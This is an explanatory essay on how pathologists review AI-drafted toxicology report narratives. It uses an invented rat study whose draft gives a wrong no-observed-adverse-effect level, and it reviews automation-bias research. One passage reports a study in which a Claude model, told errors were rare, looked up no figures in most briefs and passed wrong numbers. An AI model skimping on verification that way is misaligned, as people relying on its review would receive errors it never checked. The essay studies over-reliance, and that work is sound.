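# Human Review of AI-Drafted Toxicology Reports: What Edit Rates Show About Over-Reliance

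## How a toxicology report is written and where an AI draft enters

In a toxicology study, researchers give a substance to groups of animals at several doses, keep one group untreated for comparison, and look for harm. Regulators expect such studies before a new drug is given to people. Much of the evidence comes from examining the animals' tissues under a microscope. A veterinary or medical pathologist, called the study pathologist, does this and signs a pathology report. The prose part of the report, called the narrative, describes and interprets the findings. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write a first draft of the narrative for the study pathologist to review.

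The pathologist's signature on an AI-drafted report shows a regulator that the pathologist approved the text, but not how closely they compared the draft with the data. A laboratory that keeps the draft can at least measure how much of it the pathologist changed, which is called the edit rate. How informative the edit rate is depends on how the report is written and what the pathologist has already seen by the time the draft appears.

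### From the last dose to the tables

Safety studies intended for regulators follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of legally enforced quality rules. The American version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), covers staff, facilities and equipment. It also provides for a study director, who is responsible for the whole study, and a quality assurance unit independent of the people doing the work. Companies also run exploratory studies outside GLP, for instance to choose doses.

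This section and later ones use an invented study as an example. A laboratory doses four groups of 10 male rats with 0, 10, 30 or 100 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day) for 13 weeks. A real study would include females, but they are left out here to keep the numbers small.

After the last dose, staff kill the rats and perform a necropsy, the animal equivalent of an autopsy. *Anatomic Pathology* (Herbert, Malarkey and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this in studies for the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). It lists more than forty tissues to collect and says the animals should be killed within a day of the last dose, before damaged organs start to repair themselves. Technicians weigh the main organs, preserve the tissues and mount thin stained sections on glass slides.

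The study pathologist reads the slides animal by animal and records a diagnosis for each abnormality, usually with a severity grade: minimal, mild, moderate, marked or severe. Zuraw points out in *AI in Non-Clinical Pathology*, a page for the contract laboratory Charles River, that these grades are ordinal. A moderate lesion is worse than a mild one, but the scale doesn't measure how much worse.

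Software then compiles the entries into summary tables showing how many animals in each group had each finding. Under the NIEHS specifications, the pathologist checks these tables for trends and, if one is significant, re-examines the tissue involved from all animals of that sex and species to confirm the diagnosis. So the pathologist has normally examined the important findings twice before writing about them.

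In the invented study, only the liver shows anything related to the drug.

| Liver finding (invented data) | 0 mg/kg/day | 10 mg/kg/day | 30 mg/kg/day | 100 mg/kg/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males examined | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Liver-cell enlargement, minimal to mild | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Single-cell necrosis, minimal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Single-cell necrosis means that individual liver cells have died here and there, with healthy tissue around them.

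### Which findings count as harm

The pathologist next decides which findings the drug caused and which of those are adverse. *CSL-Tox*, a framework for comparing short and long toxicity studies, defines "adverse" as harmful to the test animal and attributes most non-adverse findings to the drug's expected pharmacology. Some non-adverse changes are adaptive, meaning that the tissue adjusts to the drug and keeps working. Liver-cell enlargement is the standard example. The liver uses enzymes to break down foreign chemicals, and a rat dosed daily often makes more of these enzymes, which swells the cells. The swelling usually goes down once dosing stops. In the invented study, the pathologist judges the enlargement adaptive and the necrosis (cell death) adverse.

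Real cases can be less clear, since some pathologists would also call the enlargement adverse once necrosis appears beside it. *Toxicology Paradise* describes a 2019 American College of Toxicology workshop where toxicologists, pathologists and regulatory reviewers agreed that it is hard to sort adverse from non-adverse findings, and that the number that depends on this distinction is not always easy to set.

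That number is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose with no observed harmful effect. *Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (European Food Safety Authority [EFSA], 2017) derives it in two steps. For each adverse effect, the assessor finds the highest dose without that effect, using statistical tests and expert opinion to compare each dose group with the controls. The lowest of these doses is the study's NOAEL. In the invented study, the only adverse effect is necrosis, which is present at 30 mg/kg/day and absent at 10, so the NOAEL is 10 mg/kg/day.

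A purely statistical reading would have put the NOAEL at 30. With ten rats per group, necrosis in five treated animals against none in the controls is statistically significant at the usual threshold (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, p = 0.03), but two against none is far from significant (p = 0.47). The pathologist counts the two rats anyway, because they have the same lesion as the high-dose animals and the lesion becomes more common as the dose rises. EFSA's later *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) treats expert judgement as part of the decision and accepts that different assessors may decide differently. It also notes that studies with small groups tend to yield higher NOAELs, which is a good reason not to dismiss two rats out of ten.

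### Narrative, peer review and signature

According to the textbook chapter *Preparation of the Anatomic Pathology Report for Toxicity Studies*, the pathologist should write a concise narrative that identifies the target organs (those the drug affected) and explains what the findings mean. The pathologist also has to relate the findings to dose and to other measurements in the study, say whether they are reversible, and explain how they bear on the NOAEL.

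Later readers rely heavily on the prose of a toxicology report. *CSL-Tox* extracted toxic effects, and whether the toxicologist in charge had considered each one adverse, mainly from the summary and conclusion sections of study reports. Later work can repeat an error in those sections without including the table that would have exposed it.

A second pathologist often reviews the work before the report is final. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021), notes that the GLP rules do not specifically address this review, but recommends written procedures and a signed statement whenever a laboratory does one. NIEHS's training module, *Peer Review in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), describes the form most common in industry. The study pathologist finishes all the slides and drafts the report, and the peer reviewer then reads a subset of the slides,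 generally covering every target organ the study pathologist identified, every tumour, and all tissues from animals that died early. The reviewer also reads slides from a random selection of other animals, in case the study pathologist missed something.

The peer reviewer confirms the target organs and the NOAEL, and checks for diagnostic drift, a shift in the study pathologist's criteria during a long study. The two pathologists need not agree on every diagnosis, but if they cannot agree on something critical, a panel of experts called a pathology working group settles it.

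FDA wants the study pathologist to write the narrative before this kind of peer review begins. If an AI system drafted the narrative, the reviewer therefore starts from that draft with any changes the study pathologist made. The pathology report need not record changes that result from the review, and laboratories typically do not document the discussions, according to NIEHS. Anyone who later compares an AI draft with the signed report may see that somebody corrected an error but be unable to tell which pathologist noticed it.

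The study pathologist alone is responsible for the pathology report, and FDA advises the peer reviewer not to sign it. The quality assurance unit checks the final study report against the raw data and adds a signed statement, and the study director signs and dates the final report, as the rule in FindLaw's *Reporting of nonclinical laboratory study results* (2025) requires.

### How an AI system drafts the narrative

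An AI draft enters after the tables and before the peer review, when the study pathologist would otherwise start writing from scratch. A language model can draw only on its training data and the text it is given, so software must supply the results of a new rat study before the model can report them.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual techniques in the context of human pathology. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents when a request is made and adds them to the model's input, which also lets a reader trace a statement to its source. With tool use, the model can call other programs, for example to query a database. An "agentic" system combines these in a loop. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done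 or a human has to decide. Retrieval reduces errors on specialised questions but doesn't eliminate them, and an early mistake in a loop can carry over into every later step.

*Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper that presents a proposal for toxicology from a closed roundtable. The AI firm Histofy hosted the roundtable in June 2025, during the annual meeting of the Society of Toxicologic Pathology in Chicago. Six of the 17 authors work at Histofy, and most of the others work at drug companies, including AstraZeneca, GSK and Roche, or at the contract laboratory Labcorp. The paper reports no measured results, so it is best read as an account of what a vendor and its prospective customers would like an agentic AI system to do.

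Pathologists mostly want relief from time pressure. Microscopy comes near the end of a study and final deadlines rarely move, so earlier delays leave them less time, and they spend much of what remains pulling data out of disconnected systems. A ready-made draft is therefore appealing, but whoever has to check it would also be short of time.

The system in the white paper has five specialised agents and a planner agent that coordinates them:

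- A data ingestion agent gathers the study's tables, images and design details in one place.
- A data analytics agent looks for statistically significant findings that may depend on dose. It might also identify and grade lesions on scanned slides.
- An evidence integration agent searches publications and regulatory databases for precedents and known mechanisms. The authors also want such systems to draw on a company's own earlier reports.
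- A report generation agent assembles all this into a narrative with citations.
- A QA agent audits the text for completeness and consistency, including agreement across datasets.

The pathologist puts questions to the system in ordinary language, then corrects and approves what it produces.

How much the pathologist can check depends a good deal on whether the analytics agent has done its optional job of proposing lesions and grades. A study pathologist who has read the slides unaided knows first-hand the livers that the draft describes. If the agent proposed findings first, the tables also come partly from AI, so comparing the draft with them is a weaker test.

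The participants insisted that the system be an assistant and that the pathologist keep full editorial control. Several had encountered AI tools that invented plausible references, and the group wanted citations, confidence scores and direct links to the underlying data. Rajpoot and colleagues also call for guardrails that help the pathologist "consciously criticize" the output, but they do not specify what these would be.

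Their roadmap has five phases. A laboratory first maps its reporting process and asks the people involved where the problems are. It then runs pilots outside GLP, ideally on completed studies, so that a poor draft can't harm a live project. In the third phase, developers and users refine the system together and benchmark it against the traditional process. The laboratory uses the system in GLP studies only in the fourth phase, after formal validation, with new operating procedures, audit trails, and training in how to interpret and edit AI text. The fifth phase is a long-term hope for shared reference datasets and common standards across the industry. They suggest repetitive, high-volume work, such as 13-week rat studies, for GLP pilots, and one of their measures of success is the proportion of AI text left unedited.

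### Measured results and vendors' claims

The available measurements come from a related document, the Investigational New Drug application (IND), which a company files before a drug's first human trial in the United States. An IND includes written summaries of the drug's pharmacology, pharmacokinetics (its passage through the body) and toxicology. These summaries condense finished study reports, so AI drafting happens a stage later than it would for a pathology narrative.

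*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a system called AutoIND on two applications that the FDA had already cleared. The researchers work for or consult for AutoIND's maker, Weave, and the drug company Takeda, and the two firms paid for the study. One application was based on 61 reports (18,870 pages) and the other on 58 (11,425 pages). The team tuned its prompts on five reports from each application and excluded those reports from the quality assessment.

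AutoIND produced first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, against about 100 hours by hand, which the paper presents as a 97% saving. The AutoIND times were measured, but the 100 hours is an estimate based on the experience of Takeda's writers. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to correct the drafts, so the saving on a finished document is unknown.

A single experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts under seven headings, and the totals were 69.6% and 77.9% of the maximum. Correctness stayed above 89% throughout. Toxicology scored worst on completeness (32% and 59%) and very low on emphasis (6.7% and 37%), because the drafts described methods at length and gave too little emphasis to results. The drafts were also three to five times as long as expert-written documents. The paper interprets the overall scores as meaning that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but it does not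 derive this from a count of edits, and elsewhere it puts the share of cases that needed shortening at 70–80%.

Eser and colleagues' finding of no critical regulatory errors is harder to accept. They defined these in advance as misstatements or omissions likely to alter how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance, and gave two examples: a wrongly attributed NOAEL and a missing analysis of the dose formulations, the GLP check that the animals' doses contained what they should. Yet they also list NOAELs that AutoIND assigned to in-vitro studies, which use no animals, and say that the drafts omitted the required dose-formulation analysis every time. AutoIND also described adverse effects where the source reported none, reported dose-response relationships that did not exist, and wrote "increased" for "decreased". The expert panel thought that no single error would necessarily make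 a submission fail, which may explain why none was counted as critical. But several look like material errors, meaning wrong or missing statements that could change a conclusion, and the list of errors is better evidence than the reported absence of critical ones.

AutoIND is also an old system. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model far behind those of late 2026, so such errors are probably less frequent now. The types of error are still instructive because most of them occur in text that reads well.

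Vendors' accounts from within toxicology are mainly about images. Zuraw describes a Charles River tool that flags possible lesions on digital slides during the first reading and the peer review. She reports more than 300 GLP studies completed on digital slides and more than 45 regulatory submissions that included data from them. These are the company's own figures for studies read on a screen. Her page does not discuss AI-written narratives.

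Two other publications from 2026 deal more directly with text. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes a case study in which researchers used mainly ChatGPT to derive a permitted daily exposure for one chemical, acetyl tributyl citrate. The model helped find and summarise literature, but its outputs varied. AI-drafted reports have been studied far more in human medicine, but *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) still describes the reporting of safety and human oversight there as sparse and inconsistent.

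### A draft with an error in it

Suppose that the laboratory in the invented study uses a drafting system, and that it returns this paragraph:

> Treatment-related microscopic findings occurred only in the liver. Minimal to mild liver-cell enlargement occurred in 4 of 10 males at 30 mg/kg/day and 9 of 10 at 100 mg/kg/day, and is consistent with an adaptive response. Minimal single-cell necrosis, an adverse finding, occurred only at 100 mg/kg/day, in 5 of 10 males. No treatment-related findings occurred at 10 mg/kg/day. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for males in this study is therefore 30 mg/kg/day.

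The correct version reads:

> Treatment-related microscopic findings occurred only in the liver. Minimal to mild liver-cell enlargement occurred in 4 of 10 males at 30 mg/kg/day and 9 of 10 at 100 mg/kg/day and is consistent with an adaptive response. Minimal single-cell necrosis, an adverse finding, occurred in 2 of 10 males at 30 mg/kg/day and 5 of 10 at 100 mg/kg/day. No treatment-related findings occurred at 10 mg/kg/day. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for males in this study is therefore 10 mg/kg/day.

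Two of the five sentences differ. Software could plausibly make this mistake, because an analytics step that passed on only statistically significant differences would keep the necrosis at 100 mg/kg/day and drop the findings in the two rats at 30. The mistake would make any human dose limit calculated in proportion to the NOAEL three times as high as it should be.

The faulty paragraph is also coherent, because 30 would be the right NOAEL if necrosis were confined to the top dose. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the study pathologist has to look up the necrosis row in the table or remember the livers of those two rats.

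## What over-reliance and automation bias mean

Over-reliance means accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over one's own judgement or contradicting evidence, is one possible cause. A study pathologist who signs the faulty paragraph may have relied on the AI too much, but might also have gone through the table and skipped a row, or noticed the two rats and thought them unimportant.

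### Errors of commission and omission

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in a study of pilots on a simulated flight, according to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) by Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on later experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without verifying it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

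In one of the experiments, 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The aided students overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid. The aided students also followed nearly four of the six wrong instructions. Yet they handled more of the 100 events correctly (89 against 84), so an aid can improve average performance while causing errors that people would not have made alone.

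In the rat study, the draft states that necrosis "occurred only at 100 mg/kg/day". A pathologist who accepts that sentence makes a commission error, because their own table contradicts it. An omission error could occur if the draft had left out the word "only" and left the NOAEL blank. Every sentence would then be true, but the draft would not mention the two rats with necrosis at 30 mg/kg/day, and a pathologist who didn't notice might enter 30 mg/kg/day as the NOAEL. To find the gap, the pathologist would have to look for each row of the table in the text, because checking each sentence against the table would not expose it.

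### Complacency, anchoring, confirmation bias and fatigue

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency, which researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, so a pathologist with three reports due might neglect the AI-drafted one. Parasuraman and Manzey think the two phenomena overlap, with attention central to both. They found both phenomena in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

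The word "complacency" also implies blame, and Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what it is or how to measure it. To say that someone looked too rarely, one needs to know how often they should have looked. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* works this out for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was.

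Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of the first piece of information a person receives. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a section are abnormal, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight given to the AI estimate is 0.5. Moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate.

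In the rat study, a pathologist who reads "30" first may ask whether there is enough reason to change it, instead of working out the NOAEL from the necrosis row. Anchoring might lead them to keep 30 and add a cautious remark about the two rats. They can't compromise on 20, because the NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or favoring information that supports what one already believes. A pathologist who wrongly decided at the microscope that only the top dose mattered would welcome a draft that agreed. The mistake would be their own, and they would probably have written the same NOAEL without AI.

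Fatigue makes people careless with any text, including their own. In Skitka's study, the aided and unaided students watched for the same events over the same length of time. If tiredness or boredom alone had caused the misses, both groups should have missed about the same number.

An aid can also cause errors by people who don't trust it. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. They describe how false marks take up so much of a reader's time and attention that the search for real cancers suffers. Something similar could happen with AI-drafted prose that is far too long, as AutoIND's was. A pathologist who distrusts such a draft might spend the afternoon cutting it down and have no time left to check the necrosis row.

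### When deferring is justified

A pathologist who re-derived every count in a very reliable draft would waste some time. It therefore seems reasonable to check less as drafts improve, provided that the pathologist knows how often drafts are wrong, the errors are not concentrated in the hardest passages, and the time saved outweighs the harm from errors that the skipped checks would have caught.

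Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical model of this trade-off. A draft contains a serious error with probability q. Finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Each further minute therefore adds less than the one before. Repairing a found error costs R minutes, and an error that slips through costs someone c minutes later. The total expected cost is lowest when the reviewer checks for

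V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves on average. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes (10 hours), so the threshold is about 0.85%. The table compares that case with an invented one in which a missed error wastes 200 hours.

| Share of drafts with a serious error | Best checking time if a miss costs 10 hours | Best checking time if a miss costs 200 hours |
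|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1% | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 4 minutes |

So under the model, reviewers should check less as drafts improve, but they should cut back slowly when errors are serious. As long as checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who follows the formula lets errors through at the rate q†, whatever the error rate of the drafts. Better drafts therefore save this reviewer time but don't make the signed reports more accurate.

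In this model, over-trust means underestimating the error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. When the harm from those errors is also counted in minutes, the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall. These figures assume an error rate high enough that the over-trusting reviewer still does some checking. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious.

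Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on language models, not people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, 30%, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from not looking. A human reviewer could also look at the right row and misjudge it.

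The assumption that the reviewer knows the error rate is hard to satisfy for toxicology narratives. A laboratory has to estimate the rate by auditing drafts, and 30 audits without a serious error are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 9.5%. Lijo calculates that a laboratory needs about 3/q† clean audits to show that the rate is below the threshold q†. This means 352 drafts in his example, or about 7,200 if a miss is counted as a loss of 200 hours. A new version of the drafting system could change the error rate and make the older audits less relevant.

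Knowing an aid's error rate might not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Lijo's account of over-trust as a false belief does not explain this.

The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Most sentences in a narrative repeat counts from the tables, while a few interpret them. Suppose that a narrative has 100 sentences, that on average one is wrong, and that the errors always fall among the five sentences on which the NOAEL depends. The overall error rate is 1%, but for those five sentences it is 20%. The necrosis at 30 mg/kg/day is a plausible place for an error, because deciding whether the drug caused it takes judgement as well as a significance test. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool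 can reduce errors on common cases and add them on rare, difficult ones. If the difficult cases have the worst consequences, total harm may rise even as the number of errors falls. A laboratory that knows where errors cluster can reasonably spend less time on the other passages, which is different from checking everything a little less.

Whether a check is worth the time also depends on the passage. Comparing the sentence about necrosis with the table takes perhaps a minute. Missing the error could lead to a human dose limit that is far too high, and the possible harm to volunteers is hard to express in minutes of office work. The peer reviewer might still catch the error, which lowers the expected harm, but only if that reviewer doesn't assume that the study pathologist has already checked. The pathologist saves the minute while other people would bear most of the harm from a missed error,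 so a pathologist who is short of time has a reason to check less than is best overall.

Once a laboratory has audited enough of the AI's routine descriptions, a pathologist can justify deferring to them. Deferring to the AI on the sentences that support the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is much harder to justify, and better drafts alone will not change that soon.

### Process or outcome

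*Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the usual definition of over-reliance: accepting AI output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision to AI when that is inappropriate. The first part concerns the outcome and the second concerns how the person worked, a distinction Fok and Weld draw in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Under outcome-graded reliance, a person acts appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Under strategy-graded reliance, they act appropriately if they defer when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. Fok and Weld think the outcome standard is flawed because it judges a decision by something the person could not yet know.

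A pathologist might carefully check every statement against the tables, find nothing wrong, and sign the draft unchanged. If the draft is correct, signing it is appropriate under both standards. If it contains an error the pathologist missed, the outcome standard counts signing it as over-reliance. That seems wrong, because the mistake did not come from checking too little, and even a reviewer who follows Lijo's formula exactly lets some errors through.

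Under the outcome standard, a pathologist who signs a draft without checking it has not over-relied if the draft happens to be correct. But if one draft in 50 contains a material error, the same habit will produce a bad report about once in every 50. Given the harm a wrong NOAEL can cause, signing without checking is over-reliance every time, even when the draft is correct.

A harder case is a pathologist who corrects the style throughout but leaves the necrosis sentence and the NOAEL of 30 unchanged. The report is wrong, even though the many edits show that the pathologist read the draft. Whether they over-relied on it depends on whether they checked the necrosis sentence against the table. If they didn't, they over-relied on the draft's facts while trusting its wording very little. If they did but decided that the necrosis in two rats was a chance finding, they made an error of judgement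 that they might equally have made without AI.

To call the error automation bias, one also has to show that the draft caused it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that this requires knowing how people perform before and after they see the AI's output. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and leave it undefined when the two answers are the same.

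The rat study provides part of this comparison. The pathologist recorded necrosis in two rats at 30 mg/kg/day before the draft existed, so if they sign a sentence that denies it, they abandon their own correct finding. Rosbach and colleagues count such reversals to measure automation bias. The pathologist may not have recorded a NOAEL before seeing the draft, and one who relies on statistical significance might have chosen 30 mg/kg/day without it.

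Over-reliance thus depends on how the reviewer checked the draft, judged against the error rate and the stakes. Outcomes are only evidence of it, and a single report is weak evidence, because careful reviewers sometimes miss errors and a careless reviewer can approve a draft that happens to be correct. Repeated misses are stronger evidence, especially if the reviewer could have found each error by checking the table for a minute.

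## How often experts follow wrong AI advice

An experiment can measure over-reliance more directly than a laboratory can from its signed reports. The researchers know the right answer and what the AI advised, and can ask an expert to judge the same case with and without the advice. Almost all of these experiments come from human medicine. Experts give a diagnosis or a number in most of them and correct a text in only a few, such as Biro and colleagues' experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients.

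### Tumour cell percentages

Rosbach and colleagues chose a task fairly close to a study pathologist's work. Their 28 participants (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories use this number to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. The participants first made the estimates alone, then repeated them at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real cell detector that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. Rosbach and colleagues do not report whether any participants were veterinary pathologists, only that all of them routinely worked with pathology samples in clinical settings.

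The AI improved the estimates on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were rushed. To see whether the AI also misled people, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38.

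So the AI made the percentages more accurate but, in these 67 cases, did more harm than good. This is possible because the threshold count ignores how far an estimate moves. A participant who goes from 70% to 50% when the truth is 45% gets much closer without affecting the count, while one who goes from 24% to 26% may turn a right classification into a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 overturned judgements by all 560 assisted estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include every estimate for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so a rate based only on wrong AI advice would be higher. They do not report how many images the AI put on the wrong side of 25%, but all 28 participants saw the same AI estimates, so each such image accounts for 28 of the 560. If there were five such images, the rate would be 38 out of 140, or 27%, and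 if there were ten, it would be 14%.

The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Everyone did the unaided round first, and no comparison group did two unaided rounds. Pathologists who repeat an estimate after two weeks will sometimes give an answer on the other side of the threshold even without AI advice.

### How much weight the AI's estimate received

The weight of advice, introduced above, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A participant who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 50% has a weight of 1.5. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always stays within the range:

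reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

A participant who starts at 20%, sees 40% and settles on 32% scores 12 / (8 + 12) = 0.6. The average score was 0.51. This version also has a weakness, because it ignores direction, so someone who reacts against the AI and goes from 20% down to 10% still scores 0.25. But a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with a weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the participant's own.

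Participants gave bad advice less weight. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, its weight was 0.74, and when it was further away, 0.30. Even the lower weight can do damage. Suppose that a participant correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI wrongly puts it at 40%. The fitted model for bad advice predicts a final estimate of

0.64 × 20 + 0.30 × 40 + 2.2 ≈ 27

This is on the wrong side of 25%, although the participant mostly stuck to their own view.

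### Time pressure, experience and confidence

For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown. They overturned 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting errors were larger with it (27.8 percentage points on average, against 19.4). They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure (0.48, against 0.41). Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the countdown on how often participants overturned correct judgements. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a reporting deadline. Unlike the participants, a study pathologist who is short of time can choose which passages to check.

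More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The reliance score fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level experience scale, so the estimated score for people with more than 15 years of experience was about 0.18 lower than for those with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years of experience.

Participants who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. The second result may just mean that people feel surer when a computer's answer matches their own. Either way, a pathologist's confidence in a report written with AI is poor evidence that they checked it.

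### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much higher rates in an older experiment, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

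| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced radiologists were much more accurate than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but about equally accurate when they were right. Even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table compares accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping the radiologists.

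Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. When working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, but only 39% when working with the AI. These unmarked cancers resemble the two rats with necrosis at 30 mg/kg/day that the draft leaves out. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

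People may also defer to wrong advice from other people. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A faulty draft from a trusted colleague might therefore mislead a study pathologist about as much as one from an AI.

### A trial with rare AI errors

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which the AI was rarely wrong. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung pathology cases with and without the image-analysis model PulmoFoundation. Half started with the AI and half without it, and they switched after four weeks, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologists were right in 83.2% of cases without the AI and 91.7% with it, and their median time per case fell from 95 to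 76 seconds.

The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those 120 (78%). In 12 of the 93, the pathologist had been right without the AI and gave up the correct diagnosis. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI may have reinforced the mistake but did not create it.

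Those 12 are only 0.2% of all assisted readings, but they are 35% of the 34 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. The second rate is more relevant to the invented rat study, where the draft contradicts the pathologist's own correct finding.

Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain all 12 changes. When pathologists started with the right answer and the AI was also right, they switched to a wrong answer in only 20 of 4,347 readings, or about 0.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the cases the AI got wrong were harder, and correct advice should make people more consistent.

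### Trials with language models

Language models give advice in prose, so trials with them are a little closer to reviewing a draft. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients, and a random draw decided whether they saw the assistant's suggestions. The assistant still produced suggestions when they were hidden, so the researchers could count how often doctors agreed with wrong suggestions they had not seen.

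Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when the suggestion was hidden. Much of the apparent agreement with the AI would therefore have occurred without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. The trial was too small to show whether doctors over-relied on the AI a great deal or not at all.

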